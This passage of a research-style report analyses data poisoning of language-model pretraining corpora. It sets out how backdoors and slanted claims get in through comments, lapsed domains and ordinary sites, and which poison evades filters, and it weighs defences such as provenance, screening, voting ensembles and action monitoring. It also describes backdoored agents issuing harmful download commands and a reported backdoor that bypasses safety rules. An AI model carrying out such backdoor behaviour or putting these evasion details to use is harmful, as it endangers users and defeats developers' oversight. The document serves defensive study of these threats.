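| Harmful answers after a trigger | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claims that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

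The paraphrasing model kept text that looked meaningful and dropped what looked like noise. For 250 poisoned documents to survive the rewriting, an attacker would have to insert about 21,000 with the gibberish backdoor, but only about 380 with the planted claims.

Graf and colleagues measured only the rewritten text and trained no models on it. Their result also applies only if the rewrites replace the originals. A developer who trains on both keeps all the poison and may add a reworded copy of each claim that survives. The triggers in the test were meaningless strings, which a paraphrase is likely to drop. Hu and colleagues planted an agent backdoor triggered by an ordinary file path, which a careful rewrite of a technical page would probably keep.

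Rewriting a text makes its origin harder to establish, because the new version has a different hash and author and may draw on several sources. A developer can mostly solve this by storing a link from each rewrite to its source pages and applying the same vetting rules to those pages. The rewriting model needs vetting too, because a model can pass on a tendency that is not visible in the text it writes, as Clarke and colleagues showed with lists of numbers. The Common Pile avoids this issue because it excludes model-written text, again over doubts about licensing.

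### Whether scarcity makes poisoning easier

The withdrawal of reputable publishers could make poisoning easier, because developers still need text and may fill the gap with pages that are easier to poison. There is good evidence that these publishers are withdrawing. Fan and colleagues measured the loss of news, and Li and colleagues found that government-controlled outlets made up a growing share of state media in English web data, mainly because independent publishers had begun to block crawlers.

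Evidence for the last step is missing, since none of the developers discussed here reports loosening its standards because it had run out of text. Xu and colleagues trained their larger model on only half the planned number of tokens, but they did so to free computing resources for their next project. They also made their filters stricter between the two versions of Apertus.

The size of the effect would also depend on the attack. Losing 8% of the tokens raises the share of everything that remains by about 9% and adds no poisoned documents. This hardly matters for a simple backdoor, which already needs only a few hundred documents. It could matter a good deal for slanted claims about a subject that few sites cover. Suppose 1,000 documents discuss a small company and an attacker wrote 50 of them, or 5%. If the newspapers and trade journals that wrote 700 of the others withdraw, the attacker's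 share rises to about 17%. The weaker resistance to misleading statements that Fan and colleagues found is consistent with this, though their data contained no deliberate poison.

Scarcity will arguably make corpora safer. When good text is limited, developers gain more from selecting it carefully, and they use each selected page more often. Olmo 3 already selects and repeats pages like this. A developer who trains for several passes on a few trillion tokens has fewer sources to examine than one who takes 30 trillion from anywhere, and so can examine them more thoroughly.

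That case holds only if developers choose text by its origin. They now mostly choose by quality score, so a planted page that scores well gets repeated too, which could help the attacker. The risk from scarcity therefore seems real but modest for now, and greatest for small languages and neglected subjects. A developer who already selects and repeats text could reduce it by repeating only pages whose sources have been vetted.

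## What detection and robust training add

A developer who needs more text than vetted sources can supply will train on some pages of unknown origin. Two other kinds of defence don't require knowing who wrote a page. Detection means searching for poison in the text or for its effects in the finished model. Robust training changes how the model learns so that any poison left in the corpus does less harm.

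### The cost of reading everything

Software can read the whole corpus for a small fraction of the training budget. Running a language model over text takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. For the hypothetical corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a screening model with 1 billion parameters would therefore need

2 × 10⁹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²² operations,

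while training a 100-billion-parameter model on the same text would need

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Screening would add about 0.3% to the compute used for training. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) reports training times that allow a rough estimate of how long screening would take. Training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens took 128 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100 chips, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip. At that speed, 1,000 A100s could screen the corpus in about 30 hours.

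A larger model can detect more, but running it on every document soon becomes expensive. The usual compromise is to screen the whole corpus with a small model and run the larger one only on the most suspicious documents.

| Screening model (parameters) | Text it reads | Cost as a share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Everything | 0.3% |
| 10 billion | Everything | 3% |
| 100 billion | Everything | 33% |
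| 100 billion | The most suspicious 1% | 0.3% |

In the last arrangement, the large model can't catch anything that the small one has let through.

False alarms are a manageable problem because the developer can discard flagged documents without checking them. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean documents in a corpus of 10 billion, it flags about 10 million, and at most a few hundred of all the flagged documents might be poisoned. Checking them all by hand would take 83 working years, but discarding them removes only 0.1% of the text. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would remove less text than respecting the sites that block crawlers. The loss would matter more if it fell mainly on one kind of writing, such as technical documentation.

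The main difficulty in detection is knowing what to look for, because a classifier learns from examples and a defender can only supply examples of attacks that someone has already thought of.

### How much recall a filter needs

Like any other control, a filter with recall r multiplies the number of documents an attacker must supply by 1/(1 − r). An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to survive filtering must get 2,500 to the filter if its recall is 90%, 25,000 if it is 99%, and 250,000 if it is 99.9%.

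Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall because poisoning takes so few documents. Whether they are right depends on how many documents the attacker can supply. If K poisoned documents would get in without the filter and the attack needs n of them, the defender needs a recall above 1 − n/K. In Graf and colleagues' test of a comment attack, about 4% of the comments would have reached the corpus, which gives plausible values of K.

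| Attempts on pages with comments | Poisoned documents without the filter | Recall needed to leave fewer than 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 395 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 3,950 | 94% |
| 1 million | 39,500 | 99.4% |

A filter therefore needs near-perfect recall to stop a simple backdoor if the attacker can make a million attempts, though good recall would be enough against a less active attacker.

The claim looks too strong for the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted themselves. In a single run of their largest model, cutting the poison by 90% nearly eliminated the rare-string version of the backdoor. A million comments would deliver fewer poisoned documents than the 50,000 that remained after that cut. But a production model might need a stricter filter, since the backdoor grew stronger with model size.

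The formula also assumes that a filter catches each document independently, but documents written in the same way tend to pass or fail together. A filter with 90% recall on a test set might catch every document of nine kinds and none of the tenth. An attacker who used the tenth kind would need only 250 documents, and the defender would not know that the measured recall did not apply.

### What a filter can see

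Some poison is easy to find without knowing the trigger. The documents that Souly and colleagues used to train models to produce gibberish began with ordinary text and ended in tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. No model can predict such tokens better than chance, so a screening model with the same vocabulary should give them a perplexity of about 200,000 or more, compared with perhaps 20 for ordinary prose. The ordinary opening would lower a document's average perplexity, so the filter should score each passage separately.

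The plain-prose documents behind the agent backdoor are much harder to recognise. Hu and colleagues say these documents leave little signal for filters that look for known patterns or anomalies. The team added them to a corpus that had already been filtered, so this is a judgement about how the documents read rather than a test result.

Even so, this attack leaves a trace across the corpus, because every poisoned document has to convey the same harmful command, including the same web address. One such document looks like an installation guide, but software could find the repetition by counting if there were half a million of them on unrelated subjects. Popular, legitimate installers produce a similar pattern, so the developer would still have to investigate the addresses the software found. Counting would work less well with only a few hundred poisoned documents, and it depends on the command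 being fixed text.

Bouaziz and colleagues showed that a model can learn a planted behaviour that never appears in the corpus. They chose a secret prompt, which was a long string of random tokens, and a secret response to it. They calculated how training on this pair would change the model's parameters, then searched for other text that would change them in a similar direction. A model trained on this other text learned to give the secret response to the secret prompt. The team calls this indirect poisoning and proposes it as a way for the owner of a dataset to find out who has trained on it.

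The method worked in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters when less than 0.005% of the training tokens were poisoned. The largest model matched the secret responses so well that the probability of doing so by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵, and its benchmark scores were normal. The measure was lenient, because a response token counted as a match if it was among the model's most likely choices. The poisoner also needed to know the target model's design and vocabulary and to train a similar model first.

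Searching the corpus for the trigger or the response would find nothing. But the crafted texts were incoherent, and a quality classifier from Nvidia rated all of them low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues say a perplexity filter would also remove them, but the evidence for this is weaker because they report an average perplexity of 8.6 without a figure for clean text. A perplexity of 8.6 is unremarkable for ordinary prose, although if the figure is a logarithm, the perplexity would be about 5,400. Bouaziz and colleagues expect that further work could make the poison less conspicuous.

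| Kind of poison | What one document shows | What the whole corpus shows |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Random tokens | The same trigger in many documents |
| Plain prose about a rule | Very little | The same command and address in many documents |
| Indirect poison | Incoherent text | No trace of the planted behaviour |

Existing quality filters may therefore stop the most technically unusual of these attacks but miss the one that reads like documentation. Slanted claims are probably even harder to filter, because each may be an opinion an honest person could hold.

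### Testing documents in groups

Records of origin can make weak signals useful, because hundreds of slightly suspicious documents from one website are unlikely to be a coincidence, even if none would stand out on its own.

Suppose a screening model gives every document a suspicion score, and poisoned documents score δ standard deviations higher on average than clean ones. If a site supplies m documents and j of them are poisoned, the site's average score will exceed the normal average by about

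z = j × δ ÷ √m

standard errors. A corpus with as many domains as Dolma, about 45 million, needs a threshold of about z = 5.5 to keep the expected number of false alarms near one.

The next table applies this to 250 poisoned documents split equally among sites with 1,000 documents each. With δ = 1, a poisoned document outscores a randomly chosen clean one only 76% of the time, which is far too weak a signal to judge documents individually.

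| Sites used | Poisoned documents per site | z when δ = 1 | z when δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 7.9 | 23.7 |
| 2 | 125 | 4.0 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 250 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Grouping pages by site exposes an attack concentrated on one site even when the signal is weak. But z falls in proportion to the number of sites, so spreading the attack across ten sites is enough to hide it even when δ is 3. Detection would be harder with real scores, because pages on one site resemble each other and their errors cancel out less than the formula assumes.

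An attacker who posts comments gets this spread automatically, because the pages belong to thousands of unrelated owners, so grouping by domain would show almost nothing. Grouping the comments by account name, posting date or the links they contain might still work, but a developer would have to save those details before reducing each page to plain text.

A developer could also test a source by training small models with and without its text. By the formula above, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The compute needed to screen the whole corpus would cover only about 170 such runs, enough to test some of the largest sources.

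This kind of test is well suited to detecting poison that makes a model worse at something the developer measures. It is much less useful against backdoors, because the two models would differ only on prompts that contain the trigger.

### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

Tests of the trained model don't depend on how the poison got in. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes methods that detect poisoned models, identify poisoned inputs or force the model to behave normally. These methods require the model's parameters and a small set of clean data, both of which a developer has.

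Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal poisoning, because poisoned models score about as well as clean ones, and a long, random trigger is practically impossible to guess. Bouaziz and colleagues gave their model ordinary prompts, random characters and random tokens, and the secret response appeared only after the secret prompt. That prompt had 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 49,136, which allows about 10¹²⁰¹ possibilities. Checking a model for the secret is easy, but only for someone who already knows it. In an unpoisoned model, a given token of the secret response has only a 20/49,136, or 0.04%, chance of being among the 20 most likely choices, so a few matches are strong evidence of poisoning.

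A developer can also look for the harmful behaviour without knowing what triggers it, by running an agent on many harmless tasks and having software flag every command that downloads and runs a program from an unfamiliar address. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, poisoned agents gave the harmful command without the trigger in up to 0.06% of samples on one group of tests. At that rate, about 5,000 samples would give a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. But 0.06% was the highest rate observed, and the rate was 0.0% on a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks. If an agent gives the command less often without the trigger, finding the backdoor would take many more samples.

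A trigger made of ordinary text is more dangerous, but it may also be easier to find. The trigger in that experiment was a company's name in a file path, so a tester could try 10,000 organisations with ten prompts each, for 100,000 runs. With the 4-billion-parameter model, about half of the attempts with the right name produced the command. This search would miss other kinds of trigger, and the tester would still have to recognise the behaviour as harmful.

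Odd behaviour after an odd prompt doesn't prove that anyone planted it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), a study of fine-tuning methods that can create backdoors by accident, points out that a proper test must correct for the prompt's effect on the model before fine-tuning. In one of its experiments, fine-tuning produced no clear backdoor beyond the original model's existing behaviour. A developer who suspects poison in the pretraining corpus has no earlier model to compare with, and producing an unpoisoned one would require a second training run on text known to be clean.

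### Training many models and taking a vote

Some training methods mathematically guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples can't change the result. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposes a method whose guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like. The method divides the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote.

To assign an example to a part, they compute a number from its content, divide that number by k and use the remainder. The assignment depends on nothing except the example itself, so adding an example changes only one part and therefore only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up. The leader loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, so the gap between them shrinks by two. If the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, then, apart from a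 small correction for ties, no set of added examples can change the result if it contains at most

(a − b) ÷ 2

of them. The gap can't exceed k, so the guarantee can never cover more than k/2 examples.

A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents therefore requires at least 501 models, with the extra one ruling out a tie. Each would train on about 20 billion tokens of the hypothetical corpus. With 501 models, the guarantee covers all 250 documents only when every model produces the same answer. If 60% give one answer and 20% give the next most common, the lead is 40% of the votes, and the same guarantee requires about 1,250 models trained on 8 billion tokens each.

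*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee extends to backdoors, as long as the trigger alone doesn't mislead a model trained on clean data. If 250 of 501 models had learned a backdoor, the other 251 could still outvote them.

Training 501 models with 1 billion parameters each, a reasonable size for 20 billion tokens, would take about 1% of the operations needed to train the 100-billion-parameter model. Running them all on every request would take about five times as many operations as running the large one. The main drawback is lower quality, because each model trains on no more than a five-hundredth of the text. Levine and Feizi measured this loss of quality on three sets of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB).

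| Images | Parts (k) | Accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Poisoned images that half of the test set can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |

Voting recovers much of the accuracy that individual models lose, and the method works well for easy tasks such as reading digits. For harder tasks, adding models eventually reduces both accuracy and the guarantee, because weak models disagree.

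Writing text is harder than any of these tasks. The models could vote on one token at a time, but a sentence can often continue in many acceptable ways, so the votes would scatter and the guarantee would shrink to almost nothing. The method is better suited to tasks with few possible answers, such as deciding whether to allow a command.

The guarantee also applies to honest text, not only to poison. If no 250 documents can change an answer, then 250 honest documents about an obscure subject can't teach the models a new answer either.

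Later work has improved the method modestly. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models. A much better method may not exist. If a model needs n examples to learn a task, a dataset of N examples can supply only N/n competent voters. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection if the paper's central conjecture is true and the voters learn as efficiently as possible.

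### Making the vote practical

The guarantee covers the worst case, in which one poisoned document is enough to corrupt a model. The backdoor experiments suggest that it takes more than 100, almost regardless of how much clean text the model sees. If each model needs about 250, an attacker would need roughly 250 × k documents to corrupt most of the k models. With ten models trained on 1 trillion tokens each, the requirement would rise to about 2,500 documents. A filter with 90% recall would raise it by the same amount, but training separate models doesn't require the developer to know what the poison looks like. This estimate combines findings from two separate studies, though, and neither tested it or proved that the defense would work.

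The number of models needed also depends on how the developer divides the data. Under Levine and Feizi's rules, altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, so it can affect two models. If an attacker added comments to 250 existing pages, a guarantee would need about 1,000 models. If pages were assigned by web address, each altered page would stay in the same part and affect only one model.

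Assigning pages to models by domain would send every page from a site to the same model, so an attacker who controlled a site with a million pages could change only one vote. The guarantee would hold against 250 compromised sites of any size. This approach would use records of origin without requiring anyone to decide which sites to trust, but it would give little protection against comments that an attacker scattered over thousands of sites.

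Another result from Levine and Feizi suggests how vetted text might help. They considered an attacker who can change the labels on images but not the images themselves, so every model could learn from all the images and only the labels had to be divided among the models. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this raised accuracy from 44.5% to 89.0%, and the predictions for half of the test images could withstand 392 changed labels. A developer might similarly train one model on vetted text, copy it many times, and continue training each copy on a different part of the unvetted text. The guarantee would cover only the unvetted text, and the analogy is loose because a document contains far more information than a label.

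This kind of guarantee also requires the rest of the pipeline to treat each document separately. For example, if a planted page causes deduplication to discard a genuine one, that one planted page may affect two models.

### Labelling text with its source

Another approach trains one model on all the text but labels each document with its source. A developer could put the domain name at the start of every page, and training might teach the model which domains are worth learning from.

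*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) tested whether labels help a model learn from a corpus that is mostly junk. The useful data were invented biographies that the model saw 100 times each. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, in the form of biographies that almost never repeated, the useful knowledge the model could store fell by a factor of up to 20. Adding a special token at the start of every useful document cut the loss to a factor of two. When the model saw each labelled biography 300 times, it stored as much useful knowledge as it had from 100 repetitions without junk.

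The model learned from training alone that text after the token was worth remembering, and Allen-Zhu and Li expect domain names to work the same way. But unlike an attacker's text, which is designed to be learned, the junk was random and described other people, so it wasted the model's capacity without contradicting the useful documents.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, addressed trust more directly. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about famous people whose names they had replaced with random strings. Other training examples were definitions stating which string stood for which person. Each definition began with one of two tags, one used only for correct definitions and the other only for wrong ones.

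The team then trained the model on definitions of new strings, without any questions that could show whether the definitions were correct. The model used the new definitions more when they carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it grew with model size. It shrank as the training batches got larger and nearly disappeared when a batch contained almost all the data.

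When the tags were accurate 95% of the time, a false definition with the reliable tag influenced the model more than a true one with the unreliable tag. If real models behave the same way, poison on a trusted site could do more harm with source labels than without them. In one test, the model also learned definitions with a new tag better than those with a familiar tag, apparently even the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and the order reversed when they trained on all the data together. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will learn less from a domain it has never seen. The researchers also warn that models might be easy to poison with widespread falsehoods that seem to support each other.

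Labels are practical in real pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put web addresses in front of documents and removed them near the end of training so that the model would also work without them. This made pretraining up to 33% faster, and adding a suitable address to a prompt could reduce harmful output. The study did not examine how the labels interact with post-training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that, in experiments with artificial languages, models trained with labels did worse when a short prompt gave them little context.

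These studies measured learning and general performance, not resistance to an attacker. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) comes closest to testing a defense against a backdoor. It fine-tuned a model on data that taught it to behave maliciously when a trigger was present. Adding an instruction to the training examples made the trigger much less effective once the instruction was removed. The instruction stated that the model behaves maliciously when it sees an unusual token. It didn't have to name the trigger, but instructions that mentioned no trigger at all worked much less well.

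That last result is discouraging for source labels, because a domain name gives no information about triggers. A warning about unusual tokens also wouldn't describe a trigger made of ordinary text. *Inoculation Adapters* cites work showing that this kind of instruction can create new backdoors, so that certain other prompts bring back the unwanted behaviour.

A planted comment would also carry its host site's label unless the developer had separated the comment from the article. The labels should be reserved symbols that can't occur in ordinary text, because otherwise an attacker could write a trusted label into a page.

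A researcher could run an inexpensive initial test by repeating the 250-document experiment with a source label on every document, then checking whether the trigger still produces gibberish when the prompt has a trusted label or no label. One training run for the smallest model in that experiment would take about 66 hours on a single A100, at a speed estimated from Bouaziz and colleagues' figures.

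## Choosing how much to rely on provenance

No single control stops every kind of attack, so a developer has to decide how to divide effort among several controls. Researchers disagree about where most of that effort should go, partly because they have different attacks in mind.

### Putting provenance first

The main argument for controlling origin first is that it doesn't require anyone to recognise the poison. Stokes and colleagues point out that detectors rely on statistics, so they miss some poisoned data and flag some clean data. A hash check gives a definite answer. It can also protect the training software and the finished model, which a text filter can't do.

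Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) were early to call for data provenance, in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, after showing how hard poison can be to find. They trained a model to label film reviews as positive or negative and added 50 poisoned examples to its data. The trigger was a film title that appeared in none of the 50, so searching for the title would not have found them. The model labelled 49% of negative test sentences containing the title as positive.

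They then looked for the poison in two ways, averaging the results over three triggers. When they ranked 6,970 training examples by perplexity, the top 622 (about 9%) included only 18 of the 50 poisoned ones. Ranking examples by their similarity to the misclassified sentences worked better, but finding 42 of the 50 meant inspecting 1,555 examples, or 22%. That method also requires the defender to know the trigger. In the hypothetical corpus of 10 billion documents, inspecting 9% would mean checking 900 million documents.

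Wallace and colleagues used "data provenance" to mean documenting and analysing a dataset's sources, biases and weaknesses. Their results therefore support keeping good records more than they support admitting only trusted publishers.

### Tracing and removing a bad source

Good records help even after a poisoned page has passed the controls. Once someone finds a poisoned document, the developer can look up its domain and crawl date, pull out everything else from that domain, and warn others who use the same dataset. If the attacker put all 250 documents on one site, finding one can lead the developer to the rest.

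If an attacker posts poisoned comments on 250 different sites, each page's address leads to only one poisoned document, so finding the rest depends on whether the developer saved details such as account names and shared links.

Several developers may have trained on the same poisoned pages. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on backdoors and other hidden changes to AI models, recommends a US centre where AI developers and national security agencies would share information about threats. Such a centre could circulate the addresses and hashes of known poisoned pages.

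Removing documents from the corpus doesn't remove their effect from a trained model. If 250 poisoned documents are spread randomly through training, the first will appear on average after 0.4% of it, so returning to a checkpoint from before any poison would usually mean repeating almost all of the training. A later checkpoint might still be usable. The model would have seen about 100 poisoned documents when training was 40% complete, and attacks with 100 documents failed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Restarting from there on cleaned data would save 40% of the original computation, but their study didn't test this, and it would work only if tracing had found nearly all the remaining poison.

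### Provenance as one of several layers

One argument for layering defenses is that trusted pages carry text by strangers and there may not be enough vetted text. Banerjee and Aarne add that source vetting can't stop some attackers, such as an employee who alters the data after it has passed every check. They propose four layers of defense. The first is data auditing, which includes both provenance and filters for poisoned content. The others are securing the systems used to build the model, testing the finished model, and monitoring it in use. They consider all four "significantly underdeveloped", so a developer who has all of them may still be poorly protected.

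Developers' public statements say little about the web text they collect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, in its version of May 2026, set three relevant goals:

- By October 2026, systematically check whether training data fits the company's published principles for its models.
- By January 2027, keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems. One stated purpose is to make sure that insiders, outside attackers or AI models haven't manipulated training.
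- By July 2027, harden internal systems against attempts to compromise model training, among other threats.

On October 19, 2026, Anthropic retired the goal that included the first item. The roadmap includes no control on the origin of web pages. This omission is weak evidence about the company's practice, because the public version leaves out details that could help attackers.

### Limits on what a deployed model can do

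Hu and colleagues argue that developers can't guarantee clean data, so monitoring an agent's actions is the more practical defence. Whatever trigger an attacker chooses, the agent has to issue the harmful command before it can do damage. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, require human approval for risky operations, and have a classifier check commands before they run. These measures are especially helpful when the trigger is ordinary text, such as a file path, because removing every such path from the agent's input would make the agent much less useful.

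Monitoring can also reveal an unsuspected backdoor. Suppose a hypothetical monitor blocks and reports 99% of harmful commands. If poisoned agents issued 1,000 of them and nobody acted on the reports, about ten would still run. But the monitor would have a 99% chance of catching the first one, and an investigator could then search the corpus for the address in that command. The provenance records would show where the matching documents came from.

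The same paper still concludes that an agent's security model should cover the provenance of the pretraining corpus, as well as post-training and deployment. This is compatible with limiting the agent's actions, since provenance controls make a backdoor less likely and the limits reduce the harm it can do.

Action limits can't replace data controls, because some attacks involve no suspicious action. A chatbot that favours one company is only writing text, as it normally does. A coding agent that adds a subtle security flaw is doing its usual job with its usual permissions, so a monitor would have to find the flaw in the code. Hu and colleagues single out this kind of attack as particularly concerning, though they haven't shown that poisoned pretraining data can implant the behaviour durably. Developers who release a model's weights also can't make its users monitor it.

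For agents that run commands, more effort seems likely to help most if it goes into action limits, because these also protect against backdoors from sources other than web text. Action limits do almost nothing against slanted claims, so there the developer has to rely on controlling the data and testing the model.

### Whether the threat is overstated

Many of the arguments for worrying less about poisoning come from researchers who still take it seriously. The figure of 250 documents doesn't account for how hard it is to get them into the training data, and Anthropic adds that an attack must also survive post-training and any defences aimed at it. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the model.

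The defender has that advantage only if they look before the model is in wide use. The pretraining experiments that included realistic post-training also suggest that backdoors can survive it.

The TechRadar article *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that commercial models are hard to poison because companies filter, clean and review their data. This is plausible for crude poison, but in the test by Graf and colleagues, Olmo 3's filters removed planted comments at about the same rate as real ones. The article describes specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies as more attractive targets because they often rely on narrower datasets with fewer security checks.

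Evidence of successful real attacks is thin. Banerjee and Aarne say that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, by planting text in public code repositories. The backdoor reportedly let users bypass the model's safety rules. They cite an account the researcher co-wrote. Confirming the attack would require evidence that the model learned the text in training rather than reading it through a web search.

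A few hundred documents may well be enough to implant a simple backdoor in a production model, but nobody has shown that so few can implant a complex one. The possibility of a simple backdoor is enough to justify controls that require few resources. Rejecting most of the web would need stronger evidence of harm.

### Three attackers

The value of each control depends on how the attacker gets text into the corpus. Three hypothetical attackers each want to get 250 poisoned documents included. The first buys the lapsed domain of a respected site and fills it with new pages. The second comments under articles on many reputable sites. The third owns an ordinary website and publishes plausible technical documents there. The table entries are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

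| Control | Lapsed domain | Comments on reputable pages | Documents on an ordinary site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check downloads against published hashes | Stops it for lists of addresses, but not for new crawls | No effect | No effect |
| Vet a domain again when its registration changes | Stops it if the reviewers notice the new owner's purpose | No effect | No effect |
| Admit only vetted domains | Fails if the old approval still applies | No effect | Stops it unless the site wins approval |
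| Remove comments during text extraction | No effect | Stops most, if the software recognises them | No effect |
| Screen each document for poison | Depends on the text | Depends on the text | Weak against plausible prose |
| Compare average suspicion scores between sites | May catch it | No effect if spread widely | May catch it |
| Limit an agent's actions | Blocks many harmful commands | Blocks many harmful commands | Blocks many harmful commands |

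Provenance controls work best against attackers who buy lapsed domains. Checking hashes and registration dates takes little effort, and developers can look up whether a domain recently changed hands, even if it is old and respected.

An attacker who posts comments can get poisoned text past any rule that approves whole sites, so a developer would gain far more by separating comments from articles than by vetting more publishers.

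An attacker who owns an ordinary site is the hardest to stop with provenance controls. In a corpus with as many domains as Dolma, the average domain supplies about 220 documents, so a site with 250 would not stand out. The only control in the table that reliably excludes this attacker's text is rejecting all unvetted sites, but those sites supply most of the web text that models train on.

A developer could instead limit how many documents any unvetted site may supply. With a limit of 1,000, all 250 documents would still fit on one site. But an attacker who needed 500,000, the full dose in the agent backdoor experiment, would have to use at least 500 sites. The limit would not stop simple backdoors, but it could make complex ones much harder to plant. Nobody would have to decide which sites to trust, though the developer would lose some good text from large unvetted sites.

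### How much two layers add

Suppose that source vetting lets through 30% of the poisoned documents that would otherwise enter the corpus, and that detection lets through 20%. Both rates are invented. If the two controls fail independently, the share that passes both is

0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06.

For 250 documents to survive, the attacker must supply

250 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 4,200.

The number would be about 830 with vetting alone and 1,250 with detection alone. If an attacker posts comments, about 4% of them would reach the corpus without these controls, so 4,200 documents correspond to about 105,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues consider that many attempts feasible, so even two fairly good layers wouldn't rule out a simple backdoor.

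The assumed detection rate may also be too high. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several detectors on 5,040 clean mathematics examples mixed with 100 poisoned ones. Each detector flagged the 2% of examples it scored as most suspicious. Most configurations caught none of the poison. The best had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.378. It flagged about as many examples as were poisoned, so it probably caught about 38% of the poison and missed about 62%. With that miss rate and the same vetting, an attacker would need about 1,300 documents instead of 4,200. These were fine-tuning examples, so the rate for web pages could be quite different.

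The other doubtful assumption is that vetting and detection fail independently. If detection tends to miss the same documents that pass vetting, it removes less than its overall rate suggests. The table keeps the overall rates at 30% and 20% and changes only how much the failures overlap.

| Of the documents that pass vetting, share that detection also passes | Share of all poison that passes both | Documents the attacker must supply |
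|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent failures) | 6% | 4,200 |
| 40% | 12% | 2,100 |
| 60% | 18% | 1,400 |
| 67% (greatest possible overlap) | 20% | 1,250 |

In the last row, every document that gets past detection also gets past vetting, so the developer pays for both controls but gets no more protection than detection alone provides.

Poisoned comments on reputable pages could easily cause such an overlap, because both controls can miss a small amount of poison in an otherwise good page. Vetting admits the page because the publisher is trustworthy, and a detector that scores the page as a whole may pass it because most of the text is a genuine article.

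An attacker who knows this can do better than any row in the table, because the overall rates average over many kinds of poison and the attacker needs only one kind that works. If vetting passes all comments on reputable pages and detection passes 90% of them, about 280 documents are enough. Removing 90% of comments would raise that to about 2,800. Another detector that scores whole pages would probably add much less. A new layer is therefore most useful when it relies on a fact about the document that the existing layers don't use.

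*Phantom Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoned prompts and answers, shows why counting defences can mislead. Four of the data-level defences it tested searched for poison in numerical representations produced by the same language model. If that model represents a poisoned example much like a clean one, all four may miss it. The paper's title states that poisoning can survive data-level defences, and in some tests the defender knew exactly how the attack worked and what it targeted.

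### Testing a claim to be protected

A developer who claims to be protected against poisoning should be able to say how many planted documents get through. The most direct test is to plant harmless documents, each with a unique mark, and count how many reach the final corpus. A separate team should plant them by all three routes above, without telling the people who run the filters. The marks should look like ordinary text, because otherwise a filter that removes strange strings could make the controls seem better than they are.

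The number of documents planted determines how strong a claim the test can support. If each document survives with probability p, the chance that none of m documents survives is (1 − p)^m. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of roughly

p < 3/m

with 95% confidence. If none of 300 planted documents survived, the developer could claim that fewer than 1% get through. To show that a million comments would leave fewer than 250 in the corpus, the survival rate has to be below 0.025%, so the developer would have to plant about 12,000 comments and find none.

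Posting 12,000 test comments on other people's sites would be spam. The developer could instead post a few hundred on sites whose owners had agreed, to measure how many survive moderation and reach the crawl, then insert thousands more into saved pages to test the rest of the pipeline. The second part takes little compute, because the developer can rerun the filters on copies without training a model.

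The formula assumes that documents pass or fail independently, so 12,000 versions of one comment would be weak evidence. The planting team should use many styles and know the controls well enough to look for their weak points. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise similar exercises, in which private security companies try to poison leading models.

Counting the poisoned documents that get past the filters doesn't show how they would affect a model. To measure that, the developer could train small models on a known number of harmless backdoor documents that had passed the filters, then apply the full post-training process. The results might not hold for large models. The developer should also report how much clean text the controls removed, since a filter that rejected everything would let no poisoned documents through.

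Several published studies contain part of such a test. Graf and colleagues tested real filters but simulated the posting and crawling. The Apertus developers put their harmless poison directly into the training data, so their work doesn't show whether an outsider could have put it there. One page from a crawler trap did get from a website into a released dataset, but nobody had planted it as a test. None of these studies measures how many documents planted through real websites survive a commercial developer's controls.
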